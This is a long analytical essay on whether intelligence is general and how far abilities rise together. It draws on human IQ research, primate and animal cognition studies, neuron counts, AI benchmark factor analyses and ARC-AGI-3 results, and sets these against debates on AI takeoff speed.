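Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that human brains are too similar for their differences to reveal much about other designs, and this objection applies to all this evidence. The g factor describes how people differ, so abilities that all healthy brains share equally don't contribute to it. For this reason, the capacity to learn a language contributes little to g, although human problem solving would be impossible without it.

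As Chalmers warned, the human correlations may also not hold for machines. A person who could beat every champion at Go could almost certainly learn many other things, but AlphaGo Zero can only play Go. So the g factor is weak evidence that an AI that is good at AI research will also be good at medicine or diplomacy. The failure of far transfer in people is equally weak evidence that it won't, because a chess course makes a small change to a brain that has already been learning for years, whereas developers train an AI model from scratch on an enormous range of material. Only tests of AI models, such as checking whether their scores on different benchmarks share a common factor, can settle how far their training carries over to other tasks.

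Yudkowsky and Hassabis both stressed how many different things people can learn. People do this without perfectly general reasoning, as their mistakes on the four-card selection task show. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that AI models also reason differently depending on what a problem is about, including on that task.

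## What animal brains show about general intelligence

Brains vary far more between species than between people, so differences between species are a closer analogy to changes in an AI's design. People debating takeoff argue most over the comparison between humans and chimpanzees.

### Humans and chimpanzees

A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about six million years ago, according to *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*. That is perhaps 250,000 generations, which isn't long for new organs to evolve. Yet humans have built nuclear reactors, which are far more complex than the stones chimpanzees use to crack nuts.

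Yudkowsky infers that a modest change to a brain can produce enormous gains in many fields at once. Calculus didn't help our distant ancestors have more children, so natural selection can't have selected for a separate ability to do it. The ability must be a by-product of others that were useful at the time, and the same is true of chemistry, chess and contract law.

Yudkowsky also thinks that something important appeared suddenly. He debated this online with Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI. In the transcript, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes Yudkowsky's view as a "zero-to-one transition". On this view, humans have an underlying ability, which one might call general cognition, that rats, dogs and chimpanzees lack entirely. Shah says Christiano sees only rules of thumb that gradually become more general and have larger effects.

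Christiano answered the argument from chimpanzees in his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. He pointed out that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for skill with technology. A chimpanzee slightly better at science would have had no more offspring than its neighbours, so chimpanzees are probably much worse at science than an animal with a brain that size could be. Once our ancestors began to live by making tools and learning from one another, selection favoured those abilities and they improved quickly. AI companies, by contrast, have been trying to make useful systems all along.

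This is a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the jump from chimpanzees to humans. But it doesn't weaken the argument for generality, because selection for toolmaking and cooperation still produced brains that can do quantum mechanics.

Shulman's rough explanation of why other animals didn't become as intelligent as humans is that they gain less from intelligence. He mentions claims that, among humans, IQ correlates at 0.6 or more with success as a scientist or doctor, but only at about 0.2 with success in simple, repetitive manual work. An animal that has no hands, or that grazes all day, presumably benefits even less from being clever. He guesses that extra intelligence might be worth four to ten times less to an elephant or an orca than to a human. But an elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person, so it could feed a large brain much more easily. Shulman doesn't find explanations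 of this kind fully satisfying.

### Brains or culture

Hanson thinks humans pulled ahead of other animals mainly because they could accumulate knowledge. Chimpanzees learn some habits from one another, but their knowledge doesn't build up over generations. In his post on Overcoming Bias, he says language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, and that humans had more use for it because they had free hands and lived over wider areas. He also thinks culture brings only minor benefits until there is enough to support it.

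A calculation shows how such a threshold could work. Suppose a group starts with 100 techniques, and each generation invents five new ones for every 100 the group knows. If the young learn only 90% of the existing techniques, the group has 95 in the next generation and about 90 in the one after that. If they learn 97%, it has 102 and then about 104. After 100 generations, the group with the slightly better learners knows more than 700 techniques, and the other group has lost nearly all of its own. A small change in the brain could therefore have had huge results without making anyone much better at solving problems alone.

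The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues for the importance of culture in his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He describes European explorers who starved or fell ill in places where the local people lived well. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the locals, and their survival was at stake, but they couldn't work out in a few months what the locals had learned over many generations about finding and preparing food.

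The timing also supports Hanson and Henrich. People had brains of about the modern size for more than 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and most modern technology is only a few centuries old. Brains can't have improved enough in those centuries to explain that technology.

But an animal needs the right kind of brain to absorb a culture. People have raised chimpanzees in human homes, surrounded by language and tools, and none learned to hold an ordinary conversation. Hanson replies that chimpanzees are clever enough for some simple human jobs but don't do them because most animals refuse to take orders. That may explain why chimpanzees don't do those jobs, but it doesn't explain why none has learned chemistry.

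Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested the role of social learning more directly in 2007. They gave chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children a set of tests later known as the Primate Cognition Test Battery. The physical tests included remembering where a reward was and judging which of two amounts was larger. The social tests included following someone's gaze and copying their solution to a problem. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tests and much better on the social ones.

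This fits the theory that children have a special talent for learning from others, and that most of the human advantage comes later, from what they learn. But the results could also reflect the two years the children had already lived in a human culture, or the fact that the apes had to follow and copy members of another species. The physical tests may also have been too easy to show what a larger brain can do. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that monkeys, whose brains are smaller than those of apes, had comparable results on the same battery.

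*The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* explains how culture and brainpower may also have increased together. If animals rely heavily on learning from others, those that learn well have an advantage, so selection favours larger brains and longer childhoods. These let the animals rely on culture even more.

*Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* questions whether this loop explains why primates have large brains. Living in groups and having a large brain both have serious drawbacks, so there has to be some reason why animals would accept both just to exchange information. In one study of baboons, how well females found food at the age of one, around the time of weaning, predicted their lifetime reproductive success. Culture would have had little time to make the difference by that age. This objection is reasonable for baboons, but less so for humans, who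 have far more to teach their young.

### Whether abilities rise together across species

The human-chimpanzee comparison involves only two species, which differ in many ways besides intelligence. Studies of many species can show whether animals that are good at one kind of problem also tend to be good at others.

*Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?* (Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson, 2006) combined experiments on nine types of problem, covering 24 genera (groups of closely related species) of non-human primates. In one type, the animal had to move food sideways or push it away from itself to get it off a bent wire. In another, the animal had to work out which of several crossed strings led to food.

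An animal may fail a single test because it is nervous, isn't hungry or can't see the materials well. Irrelevant disadvantages like these are much less likely to affect it in every kind of test, so Deaner and colleagues combined many kinds. They found that some genera did better overall, with great apes ahead of the other groups, but that no genus was especially good at particular types of problem. Many of the individual experiments were small; one of the bent-wire studies compared seven chimpanzees with 16 macaques.

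Experiments in captivity may also favour species that happen to suit the apparatus. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, avoided this problem by searching more than 4,000 articles for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools and extracting hidden food. They counted the reports for each species and added published counts of deception. They adjusted most of the counts for how much each species had been studied, since people are more likely to see a well-studied animal do something clever.

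Reader and colleagues compared 62 species and found that all five measures were correlated with each other, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.74. A single statistical component explained 65 percent of the variation, whereas it would have explained only about 20 percent if the measures had been unrelated. The pattern remained when they left out the great apes, so it doesn't depend on people being readier to see intelligence in our closest relatives. Species with high scores also tended to do well in laboratory experiments, with a correlation of 0.6 across 18 groups of primates.

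Closely related species are alike partly because they inherited the same traits, so counting each one separately exaggerates the evidence. After correcting for shared ancestry, a single component still explained 53 percent of the variation. High scores also seem to have evolved independently at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes. We would expect this if evolution can improve many abilities at once by changing some feature those abilities share.

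But it could also have improved several separate abilities in the same species. A monkey that finds food hidden in hard shells may benefit from using tools, trying new methods and watching its neighbours, even if each ability depends on a different part of the brain. Reader and colleagues say they can't rule this out. They also didn't measure spatial ability, so they can't say whether it follows the same pattern. Their results are evidence that primate abilities don't evolve independently, but they don't show that a single mechanism produces them all.

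*The evolution of general intelligence*, a 2017 review by Burkart and colleagues, proposes that the mind combines general and specialised abilities. Some specialised skills develop automatically and have fixed content. Others are learned and become automatic with practice, as reading does in people. A chess master's memory for positions could be another example. A general ability to learn could produce many skills of the second kind, so finding specialised skills in an animal doesn't show that it lacks general intelligence.

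Critics object to comparing all animals on tests based on human abilities. A bird that remembers where it hid thousands of seeds may do badly on a puzzle designed for apes, and its low score would be a poor measure of how well it solves the problems it actually faces. Comparing species is also different from comparing individuals, which is what human IQ tests do. Flaim (2020) calls the results of similar studies of animals inconsistent, but sees some evidence that abilities are related in similar ways in humans and other animals, and recommends better sets of tests.

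Differences between species are more relevant to the argument about AI than differences between individuals, because engineers can change an AI's design and size. The primate studies moderately support the claim that such changes can improve many abilities together, but not the stronger claim that improving any one ability would raise the rest.

### Why brain size can mislead

If some shared feature does improve many abilities, brain size is the obvious candidate. In a 2007 follow-up study, Deaner and his co-workers tested how well eight measures of brain size predicted the overall scores from their earlier analysis. Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* reports that the size of the whole brain predicted the scores well, as did the size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain most associated with thinking. Measures that corrected for body size did not predict the scores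 well.

Evan MacLean and colleagues found something similar in 2014, when they tested self-control in dozens of species of mammals and birds. In one test, an animal learned to take food out of the open end of an opaque tube. The researchers then replaced it with a transparent tube, and the animal had to go round to the end again instead of reaching straight for the food it could see. Species with larger brains generally did better, and total brain size predicted performance better than brain size relative to the body.

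Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues got a different answer when they tested 140 zoo carnivores from 39 species, including bears, wolves and otters. According to the University of Michigan's *Brain power in animals*, they put food in steel mesh boxes scaled to the animals' size. Each animal had 30 minutes to open its box by sliding a bolt. Forty-nine animals from 23 species succeeded, according to Scientific American's *Animals with big brains are better at problem solving*. Species with larger brains for their body size tended to do better. But the experiment used only one kind of puzzle, so it can't show whether those species would also do better at other tasks.

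Some correction for body size seems reasonable, because a larger body needs more brain to run it, but it is hard to know how much to correct. Body size accounts for more than 90 percent of the variation in brain size among primates, according to *Whatever you want*, a study of why research in this field produces inconsistent results. Once researchers remove the effect of body size, little variation is left to explain differences in intelligence.

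Brain size is a poor guide to intelligence across species, whether measured absolutely or relative to body weight. Elephants and whales have larger brains than we do, but few people think they are more intelligent. Mosaic's *Does Brain Size Matter?* points out that a marmoset's brain is about 2.7 percent of its body weight, while a human's is 2.0 percent.

A more sophisticated measure, the encephalization quotient, compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body weight. Humans score about 7 relative to other mammals, according to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*. But the measure ranks capuchins above gorillas, even though gorillas have greater cognitive ability.

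### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her co-workers have made these comparisons more informative by counting neurons, since two brains of equal weight can contain very different numbers of them. In the discussion with Yudkowsky, Shulman cites her comparison of a capuchin monkey with a capybara, a large rodent. The capuchin's brain weighs 52 grams and the capybara's 76, but the capuchin has more than three times as many neurons in its cerebral cortex.

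The difference grows as brains get larger. By the formulas Shulman cites, a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons would be about 40 times as heavy, because larger rodent brains pack neurons less densely. A primate brain would be only about 13 times as heavy. Evolution could therefore add neurons to a primate brain without making it impractically large. Signals also have less distance to travel in a densely packed brain, which may help its parts work together quickly.

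Neuron counts also help explain why elephants aren't smarter than humans despite having larger brains. An elephant's brain is about two and a half times as heavy as a human's and has three times as many neurons, but 98 percent of them are in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. Shulman suggests that the elephant needs them for its trunk. The elephant's cerebral cortex weighs twice as much as ours but has only a third as many neurons.

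Some birds pack neurons even more tightly than primates do. Crows and parrots have large numbers of neurons in the forebrain, which performs many of the functions that the cortex performs in mammals. Ravens' brains are many times smaller than chimpanzees', but ravens do about as well on the transparent-tube test, so judging the two species by brain weight alone would badly underestimate ravens.

Neuron counts don't fully explain intelligence either. Shulman notes that blue whales come close to humans in total neurons, but nobody has shown that they come close in problem solving. The connections between neurons, the speed of signals and what the brain spends its time learning also matter. Researchers disagree about how much evolution reorganised the human brain as it grew.

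Still, the human brain follows the primate pattern in at least one important respect. Lefebvre's (2012) review, which draws partly on Herculano-Houzel's work, reports that the number of neurons in primates rises in proportion to brain weight, so a primate brain three times as heavy should have about three times as many neurons. This fits Yudkowsky's view that humans became much more capable without a completely new kind of brain. It also fits Hanson's view, because a larger brain of the same kind might have been just good enough to start accumulating culture.

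### Brain volume among humans

People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on mental tests. Shulman puts the correlation at about 0.3 to 0.4 after correcting for errors in the tests, which raises it. At that level, brain volume accounts for about 9 to 16 percent of the variation in ability. With a correlation of 0.35, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average would average about five IQ points above the mean, though many of them would still score below it.

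The correlation doesn't show how much a larger brain would raise a particular person's score. Good childhood nutrition, for example, could separately improve brain growth and test results. Men also have larger brains than women on average, but their IQs don't consistently differ, as Deaner acknowledges in the announcement from Grand Valley State University. He takes this as a sign that some correction for body size is probably needed after all.

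Shulman cites a study that found a correlation of 0.24 between the genetic influences on brain volume and those on cognitive ability, so most of the genetic influence on ability must work other than through brain volume. He suggests that harmful mutations might disrupt brain development, and that genes might affect how curious people are or how long they spend learning in childhood. These results suggest that better development and better learning could improve a brain more than adding neurons would.

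### Generality and returns to scale

Evidence from animals supports the idea that intelligence is general better than it supports any particular rate of return. Human brains evolved under pressures that had nothing to do with science, but people can learn almost any science. Among primates, abilities as different as using tools and learning from others also tend to rise together. An AI company might likewise improve many abilities with a single change. This isn't certain, because evolution tested each animal on everything it had to do to survive, while training a system mainly to write code puts much less pressure on its other abilities.

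The effect of tripling the brain is harder to judge. On Herrmann's physical tests, two-year-old children had almost no advantage over chimpanzees. An adult with a modern education and a laboratory can do things no chimpanzee could, but that adult also benefits from what billions of other people have learned. Neither comparison measures the effect of brain size alone. A single step from chimpanzees to humans also can't show whether another tripling would bring a larger or smaller gain, which we would need to know to test Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

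Culture makes the extrapolation even less certain. If humans pulled ahead because they became able to accumulate knowledge, access to that knowledge alone won't give AI the same boost again, since today's models already learn from much of what people have written. Some critics of fast takeoff therefore consider the human breakthrough a one-time event. Other people think AI could make a similar advance, because digital minds can pass on what they learn far more completely than humans can.

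Shulman thinks the biological evidence is compatible with experience in machine learning, where a system's abilities depend on its size, how much it learns from and what its training rewards. He leans towards this view but says nobody has conclusively shown it. AI developers can train models of the same design at different sizes and test each on many kinds of problem, but biologists can't run the similar experiment of giving a chimpanzee three times as many neurons and a human education.

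## Whether AI systems improve across the board

AI companies release new models every few months, and researchers can test them all on the same *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on the others too, as we would expect if ability is general in machines. But there are other possible reasons for this pattern, and they have different implications for an AI that gets better mainly at AI research.

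### One score from many benchmarks

Comparing AI models over time is hard because the best models get almost everything right on a benchmark within a few years, or even months, and developers then move on to harder tests that were never run on older models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

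They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This equals 50 percent when a model's capability matches the difficulty. It approaches 100 percent for models far above that level and 0 percent for models far below it. A steeper slope makes the change more abrupt.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 73 percent on the easy benchmark, which puts its capability at 1. Model B scores 88 percent on it, which puts B's capability at 2. B also scores 27 percent on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark has a difficulty of 3. Model C has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 50 percent, so its capability is 3. A and C have no test in common, but they can be compared on the same scale because B took both. The formula predicts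 that A would score about 12 percent on the hard benchmark.

The paper's calculation used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. A computer searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing those scores. The scale has no natural zero, so it makes no sense to call one model twice as capable as another.

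Ho and colleagues use a single number to describe each model for simplicity, though they don't believe one number can describe a model fully. It works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81 percent of the variation on average, and it predicts METR's measurements of how long a task (in human working time) each model can complete. It is less accurate where companies have different priorities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below its prediction. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

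### How much the single number captures

*Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half the variance and gives every benchmark a positive weight. The second is only borderline significant. It gives high weights to office work and computer use, and negative weights to vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The remaining components look like noise.

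In other analyses, the first component or factor explains a larger share of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks, and cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac that found about 66 percent for 591 models. In human test scores, the g factor usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent.

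These percentages depend heavily on which tests and models the researchers include, so they don't show that machine intelligence is more general than human intelligence. Epoch AI's benchmarks include watching videos and operating a computer, whereas Krakauer's five are all text and cover general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics. Including models released over a wide range of dates also raises the percentages. If you gave the same tests to children aged five to fifteen, the older ones would do better at nearly everything, and scores on different tests would be strongly correlated even if the abilities had little to do with one another.

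Krakauer corrected for this by measuring how much better or worse each model did than its release date would predict. The first component still captured 77 percent of the remaining differences, so models that beat the prediction on one benchmark tend to beat it on the others.

Epoch AI also compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. The median correlation is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If coding and mathematics were unrelated skills, the correlation across categories should be much lower.

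A more demanding test is to predict how AI models will do on new tasks. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected the answers of 65 models to more than 100,000 questions from 163 tasks. They fitted a statistical model to the results of 55 of the AI models and used it to predict how the other ten would do on tasks they had not yet attempted. From a new model's answers to only 16 questions, they could predict its scores on 112 such tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. Their method estimated a general ability and several others for each AI model, and it predicted better than a version with a single ability. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it is less informative about the newest systems.

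Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as companies have built more specialised models. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 percent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released after September 2024. However, the later group contains only four models, and random scores for that few would give about 60 percent on average. He acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm the change.

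He also finds that most pairs of benchmarks are negatively correlated once he removes the general factor, with a mean correlation of −0.24. An average of around −0.25 is expected whatever the models are like, because when five benchmarks contribute almost equally to a factor, removing it forces the remainders to add up to nearly zero. But competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing short programs, which suggests that there are narrower abilities under the general one, as there are in people.

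### General ability or a general budget

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can raise only that ability. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

Suppose a company has one team working on its model's chemistry and another on its law, and each team raises the model's score in its subject by 10 points a year. The model scores 40 in both subjects in the first year, 50 in the second and 60 in the third. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, although nothing the model learned about chemistry helped it with law. If the company dissolved the law team, the law score would stop rising.

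AI has sometimes improved at a single task and sometimes at many. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models were trained only to predict text, yet they outperformed specialised programs at many language tasks.

Model size is another possible common cause. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.64 between 19 reasoning and language tasks. Controlling for the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in each model lowered the average to 0.48. Larger models do better at most tasks, which explains some of the correlation but not most of it.

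Kearns also reports that his preferred statistical model, which includes size, yields two large factors and a smaller one instead of one dominant factor. But a version without size gives the same result if it allows for scores levelling off near the top and bottom of each test. So the apparent dominance of a single factor can depend partly on how researchers convert scores into abilities.

The generality can be real even if model size explains much of the general factor, because a larger network trained on more text becomes better at law, chemistry and programming together. A new design that made a small model learn as well as a large one would probably have the same broad effect. An AI researcher could look for such designs, which would support the argument for an intelligence explosion. A general factor would also appear if developers bought expert-written practice material for each profession,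 but discoveries in AI research would then do much less to raise all abilities together.

### What GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3

One way to separate these explanations is to test models on tasks that nobody has prepared them for. Chollet's foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to do this. The player gets an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. Scoring depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation first tested about 500 members of the public, then set the human standard for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it.

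The best models scored below 1 percent when the benchmark came out. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with another. A *harness* is the software that passes information between a model and a task. The standard harness is the same for every company, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features designed by OpenAI, keeps the model's private reasoning between requests, and condenses the record when it gets too long.

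About five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly at these games even though it had solved an open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. It attributes the low scores to the official harness, which deleted the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on those games.

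The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 percent mostly measures how well Astra can work when it loses track of its own thinking. With the reasoning setting switched off, it still scored 96.7 percent in the harness that preserved its memory. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also manage with the standard harness, which is reasonable because real work often involves incomplete records. But a system with a poor memory may still be good at working out unfamiliar rules.

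Many people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had published this comparison too. The fair comparison is 7.8 with 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

With OpenAI's harness, Astra also used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 percent of the levels. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games. This is good evidence that AI can do more than repeat what it has practised. It isn't conclusive, because 25 demonstration games are public, and a company could train a model on thousands of similar ones. The games are also tidier than most real problems, with fixed rules and goals, which is one reason ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI.

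Other results are less even. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, yet Patel says that GPT-6 can't replace his video editor. In July, before Astra's release, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, in which AI systems struggled to learn from their earlier attempts. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi thinks a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and he still does most of his work with a Claude model. That is one user's impression, but it suggests that a company can make its model more intelligent without improving everything customers need.

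### Practising on problems with checkable answers

Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from *reinforcement learning* on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts the same problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the model more likely to use the approaches that worked.

In a simple version, the model makes 16 attempts and gets four right. Each correct attempt earns 1 point and each wrong one earns 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then strengthens each correct attempt in proportion to 0.75, its distance above the average, and weakens each wrong one in proportion to 0.25. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, nothing changes. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

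A model trained on geometry problems might learn habits that help with many kinds of work, such as checking each step or trying another approach when it gets stuck. It might also learn tricks that help only with geometry. Legal advice and research plans can't be checked quickly, so developers rely on human ratings or another model's judgement, which are less reliable than a direct test. How well AI does such work may therefore depend on how much of what it learns from checkable problems carries over.

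Patel thinks much of the skill that AI models gain in one field carries over to others. He points out that companies first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and that these models are now useful in many other fields. That is true, but he gives no measurements, and the companies were also improving the rest of the training at the same time, which could explain some of the gains. A better test would start with two copies of one model and train one of them further on mathematics alone. If that copy then did much better than the other at law or at planning a long project, the skill would have carried over.

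Claude is a less direct test, because Anthropic has concentrated on programming and on long tasks that a model does on its own. Epoch AI sees Claude's relative weakness at advanced mathematics as slight evidence that gains in one field don't spread very far. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern in most generations of the model, although the gap may be closing. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics score was within one point of the overall ECI.

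Neither result shows how much programming practice helped with mathematics. Both describe Claude's strengths relative to other models, and learning to program could improve a model's mathematics a great deal while improving its programming even more. The smaller gap could mean that skill at programming had carried over to mathematics, or that Anthropic had started to work harder on mathematics.

AI companies are spending heavily on practice tasks for particular industries, and Epoch AI considers this spending stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claude's profile. If practice in programming taught a model accountancy, companies would have less reason to pay for accountancy tasks. But even if skills carry over well, a company might still pay for the last improvements that customers notice.

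### Whether AI research needs other skills

Patel argues that skill at AI research comes first and other abilities follow. Parts of AI research have checkable answers, but a researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running and whether to believe the results.

OpenAI's staff noticed that Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 didn't fit what else they knew about the model. They read the records of its attempts and found that the harness was deleting its reasoning. An automated researcher that only tried to raise the score might have spent weeks training Sol on puzzle games instead of questioning the test.

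In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 should let researchers automate less than half their work. The model could complete some tasks that take people 14 hours, but those tasks were better defined than much of what researchers do. Many people expect an AI that masters projects lasting weeks to manage projects lasting months soon afterwards, since both require planning and correcting mistakes. A commenter on Todd's essay disagreed, pointing out that a junior programmer who can add a major feature in a few weeks can't necessarily direct the development of a million-line program.

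Developers may be able to train some of the judgement needed to choose experiments. An AI company has records of many past experiments, so it could ask a model to predict which of two designs worked better and then check the answer. This would work less well for decisions whose value becomes clear only years later, because there are few examples to learn from. It would also reward the model for agreeing with past results, even though the most valuable research sometimes shows that everyone was testing the wrong thing. I don't think these limits rule out automated research, since many small, checkable improvements could still add up to faster progress. But they do make a model's skill at running experiments a poor guide to its skill at choosing them.

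Epoch AI suggests checking whether models with a high general score also do well on a benchmark that measures something unusual. This is hard to judge because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. General ability would also become more plausible if models with similar budgets and release dates kept the same ranking across very different tasks, or if companies could stop paying for specialised practice material without their models falling behind in those fields.

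In a contingent world, benchmark scores could keep rising together for years, as long as companies could afford the data and computing power for each one. AI systems could take over some of that work by writing practice problems and programs to check the answers. Progress would be slower in medicine or diplomacy, where it can take months or years to find out whether a decision was right. If a company's models became far better at AI research but barely changed in fields it had neglected, that would be strong evidence against Patel's prediction.

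## How far above humans problem solving can go

An AI that kept improving at everything could still run out of room to improve. Three separate questions matter: whether some things are beyond human understanding in principle, how much better than people a machine could perform, and how much the extra performance would be worth. Suppose a delivery company plans its routes by hand. Its dispatcher could understand the best possible route, but a computer might still find a route 5 percent shorter than the dispatcher's. That saving might be worth millions to a national courier and almost nothing to a florist with one van.

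### Whether anything is beyond human understanding

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues in an interview published by Patel, *David Deutsch*, that humans are *universal explainers*, so no machine could understand something that people never could. A machine is *Turing-complete* if it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch argues that brains are Turing-complete, so they can differ from other computers only in speed and memory, and people can add to both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he says, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

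The astronomer Martin Rees believes some ideas may be as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes, and that extra hardware wouldn't help because our brains aren't adapted to them. Deutsch replies that any part of a brain that produced such ideas would be a computer, connected to the rest by electrical and chemical signals. An artificial device could calculate the same signals, so a person fitted with it could have the same ideas. He also thinks animals follow very sophisticated programs in their genes and don't create explanations. On this view, Vinge's comparison with a dog is misleading, because the only step of that kind is gaining the ability to create explanations, which people already have.

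The argument allows for large differences in speed and memory. A modern AI chip does roughly 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. A person working with a pencil, at one calculation a second, could in principle reproduce one second of the chip's work, but it would take about 32 million years. Patel also doubts that people can expand their brains as easily as Deutsch suggests.

A critic in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says that "quantitative limitations amount to qualitative limitations". A truly universal computer has infinite memory, which no brain has, and a limit on how much someone can keep in mind also limits which theories they can consider. The critic adds that being able to run a program isn't the same as understanding something. A person who carried out 32 million years of arithmetic might produce a correct proof without understanding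 why it worked.

alanf, who defends Deutsch on the same forum, answers that once people know how to build AGIs, memory and speed won't limit what they can understand. That may be true of people who can connect their own minds to the machines. Everyone else would be relying on the machine's understanding, as a patient relies on a surgeon's. Deutsch may well be right that nothing is inexplicable to humans in principle, but his argument doesn't show that they could keep up with a machine in practice.

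### The best possible agent

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to define the top end of the scale mathematically in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and give each agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

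Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that got full reward in the simplest environment, half in the next and none in the most complex would score about 0.31, and a perfect agent would score about 0.41. The unequal weights also let the definition avoid the no-free-lunch theorem, which applies when every possible problem is equally likely.

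Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. It considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, partly because no program can calculate K in every case. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print a string whose shortest description is over a million bits long. But that short program would itself be a description of the string, a contradiction.

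Researchers have built cut-down versions of AIXI that learn noughts and crosses and a small version of Pac-Man. The definition gives "the most intelligent possible agent" a precise meaning, but it doesn't specify how far below that agent people are. The scores also depend on the programming language used to measure K, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice of language can make even AIXI behave badly.

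### Limits on every problem solver

Some problems have no general solution. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted. The same limit applies to people if a computer could in principle carry out their reasoning.

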